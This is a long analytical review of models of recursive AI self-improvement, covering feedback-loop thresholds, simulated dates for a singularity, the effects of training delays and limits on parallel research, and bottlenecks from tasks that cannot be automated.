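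Measuring the strength of the loop directly is therefore more useful. Cunningham and colleagues argue that estimating this strength, and projecting when it might pass 1, is perhaps the most important empirical task for judging whether AI progress will sustain its own acceleration. This requires data on how much research effort increases when models improve, and how much that effort improves the next models. With such data, researchers could detect a loop strength of 0.9 while growth was still close to its old rate.

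Even a good measurement of the loop's strength would describe only its present value. AI may speed up one part of model training much more than another, so that the slower part increasingly limits overall progress. The loop's strength can then exceed 1 for a while and fall below it again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A loop can also strengthen quickly as AI takes over more tasks. An economy could go from 8% to 14% automation long before its growth had caught up with the path implied by 8% automation.

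## How soon the acceleration would show

If the combined strength of the feedback loops exceeds 1, growth in the model must explode, but the singularity could be a year or several centuries away. The date depends on how fast each field is already improving, how far the loops exceed the threshold, and which fields they run through.

### A sudden jump in automation

To estimate when growth would accelerate, Davidson and colleagues simulate their four-sector economy with growth rates based on recent AI progress. Software initially improves by 110% a year and chips by 37%. In year 0, AI takes over a given share of the tasks in each sector all at once. Those shares then stay constant, as do the fractions of the economy's resources going to each use. The loop strengths in the table use the same returns to research as the 13% threshold.

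| Tasks that AI takes over in year 0 | Strength of all loops combined | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks in every sector | 7.53 | about 1 |
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | 16 |
| 10% in every sector | 0.75 | none |

The dates for 15% and 20% come from the caption of the paper's figure. The paper's text reverses them, which can't be right, because more automation in every sector can't delay the singularity in this model.

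Leaving a fifth of software research to people delays the singularity by ten years. The loops are still strong enough for an explosion, but they exceed the threshold by only 0.13 instead of 0.33. Small differences in automation therefore have large effects near the threshold, on the date of the singularity above it and on long-run growth below it.

The strength of the loops doesn't determine the date by itself. Automating 20% of every sector creates stronger loops than automating all of software research and 5% of the rest, but it leads to the singularity three years later. This is partly because about two thirds of the strength in the uniform case comes from chip research, where progress starts at a third of the software rate. Also, when AI does all the software research, any growth in AI labour passes fully into research effort, whereas at 20% automation only a fifth of it does. The high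 returns to chip research eventually make up for this, but they describe long-run improvement in chips, so their full effect takes time to appear.

### Fast growth without a singularity, and the reverse

At 10% automation in every sector, growth settles on a balanced path and never explodes. But output still doubles every year, so it grows about a thousandfold in a decade. This would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's standard for explosive growth, which requires output to exceed its previous peak by 30%.

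The same automation share gave long-run growth of only 5.6% a year in the earlier four-sector calculation, which assumed that the numbers of workers and researchers grow by 1% a year. Software that improves by 110% a year with an r of 1 needs research effort that also grows by 110% a year. If people and other outside inputs kept growing fast enough to support the simulation's starting rates, output would also double about once a year under the earlier formula. If their growth slowed to 1%, output growth would eventually fall back to 5.6%. Below the threshold, output can therefore keep doubling every year only if the outside inputs keep growing at a pace that no workforce could sustain for long.

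Explosive growth can also look ordinary for centuries. Suppose a single loop starts with growth of 2% a year and progress is proportional to A^1.1, just above the threshold. The singularity comes after 1/(0.1 × 0.02) = 500 years, but growth is still only 2.5% after a century and 4% after 250 years. Within the lifetime of anyone alive today, an exponentially growing economy whose output doubles every year would grow far faster. If the two started level, the explosive economy would stay behind until about a hundred-thousandth of a second before the end of year 500.

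### What the dates depend on

The six years start when AI takes over the work, so they aren't a forecast for a calendar year. In practice automation would arrive gradually, and it's unclear whether this makes the simulated dates too early or too late. Progress would already have sped up before software research was fully automated, which would shorten the remaining wait. But the simulation starts with the other sectors already 5% automated, and automation might reach chip factories years after it reaches software.

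In models of this kind, halving every starting growth rate doubles the time until the singularity, so the six years would become twelve. Recent progress in software and chips has depended on companies rapidly adding staff and computing power, and might otherwise have been much slower. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues use a slower calibration, and the singularity comes later.

The simulation also uses investment rates of 41% and 25% of output, which Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. The condition for explosive growth doesn't depend on the investment rate, because any constant rate eventually lets capital grow as fast as output, but the rate does affect how quickly the economic loop runs. If an economy's capital is worth three times its yearly output, investing 41% of output adds about 14% to the capital stock each year before depreciation, while investing 20% adds about 7%.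 More realistic rates would probably delay the uniform cases more than the six-year case, because in the six-year case goods production and general research together contribute less than 0.08 to a loop strength of 1.33.

Assuming fixed resource shares is another simplification. Companies would have reason to move more chips and money into research as it became more productive, which would bring the date forward. They might also move AI workers out of research. Li and colleagues consider a single software loop in which part of the automated workforce works on something other than improving AI, such as safety research. Diverting a constant share only delays the singularity. With λ = 1.4, the value they use, diverting half of the workforce makes the wait about 2.6 times as long. But growth stays exponential if the diverted share rises quickly enough with the software's capability, for example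 to 47% once capability is ten times its starting level and 85% at a thousand times.

All these models also assume that an improvement helps research as soon as someone finds it. Ord shows, as do Li and colleagues, that any fixed delay in the loop would remove the singularity, though growth could still become extremely fast.

### How much progress software alone could fit into a year

The date when a model reaches infinity is of limited use if its equations fail long before then. A more practical question is how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, could fit into a single year after AI takes over all AI research. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who also worked on the four-sector model, had earlier estimated this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). For a sense of scale, three years separate OpenAI's GPT-2, which wrote passable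 paragraphs, from the first ChatGPT, and it took another three to get to o3, a model trained to reason through hard problems.

Forethought's scenario begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It assumes that computing power then stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software, and that nobody pauses the work to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks. Forethought attributes about half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its recent progress in one year to match three years of total progress.

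The calculation proceeds one doubling at a time. Software has recently doubled about every three months, by a measure that counts both better capabilities and lower running costs. Full automation first shortens the doubling time by some factor. The returns to research then determine whether each further doubling takes more or less time than the last. Forethought runs many simulations, drawing the four main inputs at random from the ranges below.

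| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r, with computing power fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings of the pace when parallel AI labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

At least three years of progress fit into one year in 57% of the simulations, and at least ten years fit in 18%. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. Forethought thinks fitting thirty years of progress into one would require either a ceiling that is enormously far away or a new paradigm that no longer depends on ever more effective computing power.

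The three-year estimate depends mostly on the size of the initial speed-up rather than on the feedback that follows. If software progress becomes eight times as fast and stays at that speed, a year brings eight years of software progress, which is four years of total progress. With the middle values, r falls from 1.2 to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its ceiling, and by then the feedback has made progress less than a third faster than it was just after the initial speed-up.

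The evidence for the jump is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed how far this much extra labour would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from twofold to twentyfold, and the average implies a tenfold speed-up for software. When they were asked about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their combined answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gives 15-fold. In that model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by only 2.8 times, because they get in one another's way, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Forethought chose a lower middle value of eightfold, partly because less capable AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

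The middle value of r also depends on a long chain of judgements. It starts from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. The adjustments already described for new capabilities and later improvements raise it to 4, and those for fixed hardware lower it to 1.7. Forethought then lowers it to 1.2 because ideas will have become harder to find by 2030.

Forethought also tested two more realistic versions. Letting developers use part of the software gains to shorten training runs barely changes the results. Building up the speed-up gradually over five years raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 32%. Forethought considers this consistent with its main conclusion, but the chance nearly doubles. This is mostly because this version starts earlier, with a higher r and more room below the ceiling.

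### The ceiling on software

Forethought's model includes a ceiling on how good software can get on fixed hardware. Each doubling of software quality lowers r by the same amount until r reaches zero at the ceiling, so progress slows well before it stops.

Forethought estimates how far away the ceiling is by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs very roughly 10^24 operations while learning from birth to adulthood. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, people learn about 10,000 times as efficiently as that AI. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, matching human efficiency would improve software by a factor of between 100 and a million.

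The brain itself is probably far from the limit. It has around 10^14 connections between neurons but, at one piece of data per second, receives only about 10^9 pieces in thirty years. According to the rules of thumb for training language models, a network that large should be trained on far more data, and a smaller network trained for longer could match it with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. Forethought adds smaller factors for better teaching material, for the small share of a researcher's life spent learning about AI, for the slow signals and local learning rules of biological tissue, and for the limits of communicating in words. Multiplying them gives a further improvement of 10^4 to 10^14 times. Because some of these gains may overlap, Forethought cuts the upper figure to 10^10.

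The total is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year. Forethought calls this its most uncertain input and says parts of it are guesswork. The largest documented gain Forethought knows of is far smaller, a roughly hundredfold improvement in the training efficiency of GPT-2-level models over three years. The comparison with the brain shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible, but not that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could find out how to do it.

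Much of the disagreement about software-only acceleration is about how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that such an acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude of improvement. That is about one year of progress at the recent rate, so even an extremely fast acceleration would end before it produced three years' worth. Forethought considers ten years of progress in one year unlikely because it would require nearly all of the eleven years' worth that its middle estimate allows before the limit. The four-sector simulation has no such limit.

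### How wide the spread of dates is

A September 2026 working paper, summarised on GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* page, calculates a faster acceleration. In Li and colleagues' account of it, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the doublings continued in this pattern indefinitely, the calculation would reach a singularity after 19 months.

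These figures follow from λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an r of about 1.39. A λ above 1 contradicts the usual assumption that researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the series would take about 41 months.

Research progress is irregular, even when λ and β are known. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies the software's capability by the same factor, and better software makes the next one arrive sooner on average. Whether growth explodes still depends on whether r is above 1, but the model gives a range of dates instead of a single date. The figures in the table illustrate the theory and aren't forecasts.

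| Gain from each improvement | Average wait for the singularity | Range covering 90% of cases | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If progress consists of 1% gains, the first doubling takes about 70 of them, so lucky and unlucky waits largely cancel out. If each improvement is a doubling, the first wait averages 4.5 months, about a quarter of the total, and about one time in seven that wait lasts more than nine months. Nobody knows which row is most realistic, and real progress probably mixes small gains with rare large ones, such as the adoption of neural networks in chess engines.

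As the singularity approaches, forecasts of its date become more precise in months, but not as a percentage of the remaining time. If each improvement is a doubling and the next one should take a month on average, the singularity is between 2.1 and 7.1 months away in 90% of cases. If the next doubling should take a week, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 weeks. This makes it risky to wait for a better forecast before acting. For a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months to prepare has to begin while doublings still take at least 5.6 months. Doublings in the example take 4.5 months at the start, so the preparation would need to begin before AI research was fully automated.

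Uncertainty about r widens the range much further. Li and colleagues use a distribution for r with 90% of the probability between 0.73 and 2.09, which gives a 74% probability that growth explodes. In the cases where it does, the median wait is 17 months, but 15% take longer than five years and 7% longer than ten. The average wait across these cases is infinite, even though each one reaches the singularity. When r is barely above 1, halving its distance from 1 doubles the wait, so the few cases extremely close to 1 push the average up without limit. The median is therefore a more sensible summary than an expected date, and it should be reported with the probability that the explosion never happens, which here is about a quarter.

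### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also calculate how early an observer could notice acceleration. They make detection easier by assuming that the observer sees each improvement as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and knows exactly how strongly progress would accelerate if it did. After some number of improvements, the observer must decide once whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong in either case.

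| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Time then left, in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 2 to 19 days |

An observer can detect acceleration much earlier when progress comes in small improvements. If research is accelerating, the rate at which improvements arrive rises further above its starting value with each one, whereas under steady progress it stays constant. The evidence of acceleration therefore grows roughly as the cube of the number of improvements. When the gains are a tenth as large, the observer needs only about four times as many of them, and they arrive about ten times as often. If progress comes in doublings, the observer can't be confident until the ninth, when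 research is already more than ten times as fast as at the start.

A real observer would take longer to detect the acceleration. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that someone who doesn't know the starting rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. With 1% gains, that would leave about seven and a half months instead of ten. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough, because over any given period a weak enough acceleration looks like steady progress. Outside observers also see finished models and publications, often months late, instead of individual ideas.

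The test also can't show whether automation has passed the threshold for explosive growth. It distinguishes acceleration from steady growth, but growth also accelerates before levelling off on a faster balanced path, as in the earlier example with 72% and 88% automation.

Li and colleagues' limits apply only to detecting the acceleration from the timing of improvements. Measuring the loop's strength directly could give an earlier answer. Forethought recommends watching for early signs of a software-driven acceleration and putting safeguards in place before AI research is automated. The table shows how little time there is when improvements are large, so safeguards that depend on first detecting the acceleration could easily come too late.

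## Delays in the loop and limits on parallel research

The simulated dates are calculated as if feedback were instant and research could absorb any number of extra researchers at once. In practice, training a new model takes weeks or months. A million AI researchers working for one month also may not achieve what a thousand could in 83 years, although the total working time is the same. Delays and limits on parallel work remove the singularity from most models and make the dates unreliable, but AI progress could still speed up many times over.

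### Superexponential growth that stays finite

Even without delays, growth can accelerate forever and stay finite, as it does when progress is proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of A, A^(1+ε). (In the software loop, ε is λ − β. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + ε, but here r always means λ/β.)

Suppose growth starts at 2% a year. With ε = 0.3, each tenfold improvement in technology doubles the growth rate, which reaches 2,000% after ten such improvements. Under the logarithmic rule, each tenfold improvement adds the same amount to the growth rate. If it adds 2 percentage points, growth is only 22% after ten of them. Both rates rise without limit, but under the power law each tenfold improvement takes about half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. Under the logarithmic rule, the time taken by the nth improvement shrinks only as 1/n, so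 the sum of these times is infinite.

Ord reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the logarithmic rule because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But the rule is fragile, since raising log(A) to any power above 1 brings back the singularity, and slight diminishing returns can stop the acceleration. Superexponential growth without a singularity becomes the normal case only when the feedback takes time.

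### A loop that takes time to turn

Ord compares the AI feedback loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough to ignore. In AI research, developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one, so each step can last months.

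With a fixed delay, only finitely many turns of the loop fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the gains. The explosive path in the opening table starts at 100 and becomes infinite in year 50. If its gains arrive once a year instead of continuously, the index is only about 1,800 in year 50 and is growing by 36% a year. It still reaches around 100 million by year 57, so the delay postpones most of the growth by only a few years.

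The generation time doesn't have to be fixed, because better AI may shorten it. Ord's singularity theorem covers loops whose turns vary in length. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in technology from each turn. The technology becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum.
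- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

If the generation times have a finite sum, the loop completes infinitely many turns before some date. If the gains from those turns also add up without bound, the technology passes every finite level before that date. Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other.

In one of Ord's two examples, the generation times shrink as 1/n, for example from a year to half a year to a third of a year, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it is 2 after the first turn, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth turn, just over two years from the start, A has 620 digits. But the sum of these generation times grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

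In the other example, the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth turn adds only 1/n to A. The times now add up to about 100.6 years and the gains still grow without bound, so there is a singularity. Yet the total gain is only about 69 after fifty years, and about 1,050 one day before the singularity. Knowing whether a path has a singularity is therefore almost no help in predicting how fast it grows before then.

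Ord recounts a loop that meets both conditions, described by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Under Moore's law, computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose the researchers behind this progress are AIs running on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that slower improvement can also lead to a singularity. It is enough if the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, but n times as fast is too slow.

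Solomonoff left out the growing difficulty of improving chips, but including it, with the historical β of about 0.2, makes each doubling take 0.57 times as long as the last and raises the total wait only from 4 years to 4.7. He also left out the time a factory needs to produce each new generation of chips. This omission is more serious, because faster thinking by the designers doesn't reduce that time to zero.

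### How short a turn can become

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving pretraining, the main stage of model training, takes months, while improving the scaffolding around a model can take seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffolding without changing the model inside it would probably soon run out of improvements.

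In the earlier example of a software loop with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months and keep getting shorter, leading to a singularity after 41 months. If each turn of the loop produces one doubling and can't take less than three months, every doubling from the fifth on takes three months. After 41 months the software is then more than a hundred times better than at the start, instead of infinitely better, and it is improving 16-fold a year, compared with twofold in the first year.

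Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could follow a similar course. Growth would be exponential while people do the research, then superexponential while automation shortens the generation time. Once that time can't fall further, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then level off as the technology approaches its limits.

GovAI says the most important delay for software is probably training runs, which can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. They can also make training more efficient, so that a new model reaches a given level sooner. GovAI found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

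Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates the effect of this delay. With Davidson's middle parameters, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Allowing for retraining raises this to six, which makes the wait for a singularity about a fifth longer if progress starts at the same pace. In a very aggressive scenario, retraining raises the number from one to two, which makes the wait twice as long.

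These figures assume that training runs have already become very short by the time the acceleration is well under way. Longer runs slow the acceleration much more. In Forethought's spreadsheet simulations, a first run of 100 days makes the acceleration take about three times as long as it would without retraining, and a first run of 30 days makes it take about twice as long. With a 100-day first run, the acceleration takes more than ten months, except with very extreme parameters.

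A minimum generation time still allows superexponential growth if each turn brings a larger percentage gain than the last, as in the example with yearly steps. Companies would then have to fit an increasing amount of useful research into each turn, most obviously by running more AI researchers in parallel.

### How many researchers can work at once

A laboratory that doubles its staff may only make the same discoveries twice, which adds almost nothing, whereas a factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models account for only part of this problem. Their exponent λ makes extra researchers less useful, but never useless. With λ = 0.4, having ten times as many researchers always makes progress 2.5 times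 as fast, whether there were a thousand of them before or a trillion. These models therefore imply that enough researchers could finish any project in ten minutes.

Trammell's counterexample is an effort to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to build it first.

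Trammell calls tools like this parallelization technology. They include whatever helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. In the model, this technology sets a ceiling on useful research:

effective research effort = the smaller of research inputs and parallelization technology

Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit. That could change if automation increases the number of researchers extremely quickly.

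For AI research, Trammell gives two reasons for the ceiling. The first is that some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. In a training run, for example, each update to the model starts from the result of the last. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a single chain of steps finish sooner. The second reason is that researchers have to coordinate. A million researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing, learn from one another's results and fit those results together.

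Trying everything at once wouldn't avoid the problem. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the space needed to store them all.

What happens after automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

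- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling doesn't matter and the standard results hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The software loop with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 roughly illustrates the differences. Suppose the ceiling limits research from the start, the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months, and each doubling raises the ceiling by a fixed factor.

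| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software quality | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.71 | singularity after 41 months |
| 68% | 0.84 | singularity after 75 months |
| 41% | 1.00 | a doubling every 12 months, forever |
| 19% | 1.19 | progress keeps slowing |

The boundary is at 41% because, with β = 0.5, researchers must do 41% more work after each doubling of software quality to keep up the same percentage growth. The usual estimates of r don't measure how fast the ceiling rises. As Trammell points out, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

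Progress can still speed up greatly before the workforce reaches the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling rises by 41% per doubling, as in the third row, but starts at 100 times the existing research workforce. The workforce grows faster than the ceiling and reaches it once the software is 10,000 times better. By then progress is 100 times as fast as at the start, and it continues at that speed.

Automation might raise the limit on parallel research. New copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge, without years of education or onboarding, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. A workforce that grew fast enough would still eventually reach the new limit.

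AI researchers may also improve in ways that don't depend on how many there are. They could get better at judging which experiments are worth running, and presumably won't leave to start rival companies. They might also become more varied than human teams, though today they are much less varied because copies of one model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein.

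Researchers have barely begun to measure any of this. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. METR's comparison of people and agents on NanoGPT relates progress to money spent, so it can't separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

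Trammell's underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently of one another, researchers could in principle have found them at the same time. If they build on one another, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a larger team would have helped less.

### A reproduction number for AI research

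Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, to tell whether an outbreak will grow. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R_AI = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose an improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 1%, half of that gain reaches the next system, and the next improvement is 0.4% harder to make. R_AI is then 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25, so the effects of the improvement grow with each turn of the loop. In the simple software loop, no gains are lost, a is λ and σ is β, so R_AI equals r.

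A fixed delay doesn't change the threshold of 1, because an improvement that leads to a larger one does so whether the loop takes a week or a year. But the delay does limit how quickly the effects can grow. More researchers and computing power speed up the amplification, but only up to a factor of R_AI per delay. With an R_AI of 1.25, the effect of a small extra improvement can grow by at most 56% a year if the delay is six months, or 144% if it is three months. Burtsev adds, citing Trammell, that limits on parallel work may slow the amplification before it reaches this maximum.

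Burtsev also assumes that research gets harder without bound as AI approaches the limit of current methods. R_AI must therefore eventually fall below 1, which ends the amplification until a breakthrough raises the limit. The simulations below combine this assumption with a half-year delay. In them, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a set of important tasks, is halfway between today's AI and the limit, and superintelligence is 80% of the way there. The first column follows from Burtsev's formulas, and the other two show simulated times.

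| Highest R_AI reached | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

None of these paths has a singularity, but strong feedback shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. Even an R_AI that briefly rises just above 1 shortens it by about five sixths. In the last row, the time between the two milestones is shorter than the delay, so no system built after AGI has time to contribute. The gains that lead from AGI to superintelligence were already in progress when AI reached AGI.

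The years aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured a or χ, and Burtsev sets the pace of progress so that, without feedback, AGI arrives in 2050, in line with earlier expert surveys. That pace may be much too slow. In some recent extrapolations cited by GovAI, AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

Several companies can also form a loop together. Their combined R_AI is the largest eigenvalue of a table of effects, just as Λ is for fields of research, and it can exceed 1 even if every company is below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three such companies that learn a lot from one another take 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Companies that share little take 6.1 years, even though they put more effort into research and have a shorter delay (0.3 years instead of 0.5).

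### What the thresholds and dates still mean

With a fixed delay, a loop strength above 1 still means that improvements amplify one another, but it no longer implies a singularity. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what happens later. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, since those times show how much faster the loop could get.

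The six-year date for a singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation is especially doubtful, because near that date software and chips would have to double faster than anyone could train a model or equip a factory. The equations would therefore stop holding before the six years were up, and delays would slow growth even before then. How much they slow it depends on the length of the delay relative to the acceleration. A one-year delay adds only a few years when growth takes half a century to become extreme, whereas a 100-day training run can triple the length of an acceleration that would otherwise take a few months.

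The case for a large acceleration is much less affected. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though not necessarily as soon as standard models imply. Ord notes that progress could become dangerously fast without any lasting acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

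## Bottlenecks: what happens when some work cannot be automated

The thresholds and dates so far assume that enough AI work can make up for any shortage of human work. But more of one input can't always make up for a shortage of another. A shop with 100 left shoes and 100 right shoes can sell only 100 pairs, even if left shoes become free and it orders 10,000 more. Some research tasks may depend on one another in the same way. If AI designs a thousand times as many chips but only people can test them, most of the designs will have to wait for testing.

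Most tasks can substitute for each other more easily than left and right shoes can. A more careful design may need less testing, for example, so extra work on one task partly makes up for too little on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, θ (theta). If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, firms use θ% more of it relative to human work. For left and right shoes, θ is 0. The earlier models set it to 1, which keeps AI's share of spending constant. As AI gets cheaper, its share of spending falls if θ is below 1 (the tasks are complements) and rises if θ is above 1 (they are substitutes).

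### Half the tasks automated

Suppose all tasks are equally important. AI does a fraction f of them and people do the rest, and each workforce divides its time evenly among its tasks. With ρ = (θ−1)/θ, the general formula for any θ other than 1 is

effective labour = [f^(1/θ) × (AI labour)^ρ + (1−f)^(1/θ) × (human labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At θ = 0.5 this simplifies to

effective labour = 1 ÷ [f² ÷ (AI labour) + (1−f)² ÷ (human labour)]

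More AI labour shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves the second unchanged. The table starts from equal amounts of AI and human labour, with half the tasks automated. The "response" is the percentage by which effective labour rises when AI labour rises by 1%.

| AI labour ÷ human labour | Effective labour, half the tasks automated | Response | Automated share that keeps the response at 0.5 | Effective labour with that share |
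|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 76% | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 91% | 30 |
| no limit | 2 | 0 | 100% | no limit |

With an elasticity of substitution of one, 100 times as much AI labour would raise effective labour tenfold. Here, the same increase almost doubles effective labour, and adding more AI labour can never fully double it.

The same kind of ceiling exists for any θ below 1 and any fixed f below 100%. Effective labour can't exceed human labour divided by (1−f)^(1/(1−θ)). With 90% of tasks automated and θ = 0.5, the limit is 100 times human labour. Because the limit is a fixed multiple, research effort eventually grows no faster than the human workforce, and diminishing returns then slow progress just as they do when people work alone. Explosive growth is impossible at any value of r, even the 5 estimated for chips, unless ideas keep getting easier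 to find (β below 0), in which case the field could explode without any AI.

### How fast automation must continue

Growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks. In the formula, the response stays constant if the ratio of automated to remaining tasks, f/(1−f), rises in proportion to (AI labour ÷ human labour)^(1−θ). At θ = 0.5, the exponent is a square root, so if AI labour is 100 times human labour, the ratio must be 10 to 1. This means 91% of tasks must be automated, as shown in the table.

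Once most tasks are automated, this becomes the condition Davidson and colleagues derive. Each 1% rise in AI labour relative to human labour must automate at least (1−θ)% of the remaining tasks, and this must continue indefinitely. The explosion condition without bottlenecks then applies, with the response in place of f.

The required pace of automation depends a lot on θ. If AI labour triples every year relative to human labour, AI must take over about 10% of the remaining tasks each year when θ is 0.9, 42% when it is 0.5 and 54% when it is 0.3. On an explosive path, AI labour grows faster and faster, so the required pace rises too. No human task can be left by the date of the singularity, so a single task that AI can never do eventually stops the explosion, however small its weight.

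### How far growth can follow the explosive path

"Eventually" could mean a long time. The earlier software loop, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, is an example. It runs on fixed chips with a constant number of human researchers. AI and human labour are equal at the start, θ is 0.5, and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. Without bottlenecks, this loop reaches a singularity after 41 months. The table shows what happens if people must always do some of the tasks.

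| Tasks only people can ever do | Improvement in software when progress is fastest | Top speed, relative to the start | Time until software is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no peak | no limit | 40 months |
| 3% | about 1,000-fold | 16 times | 41 months |
| 10% | 81-fold | 4.6 times | 54 months |
| 20% | 16-fold | 2.1 times | 9 years |
| 50% | progress slows from the start | 1 | 45 years |

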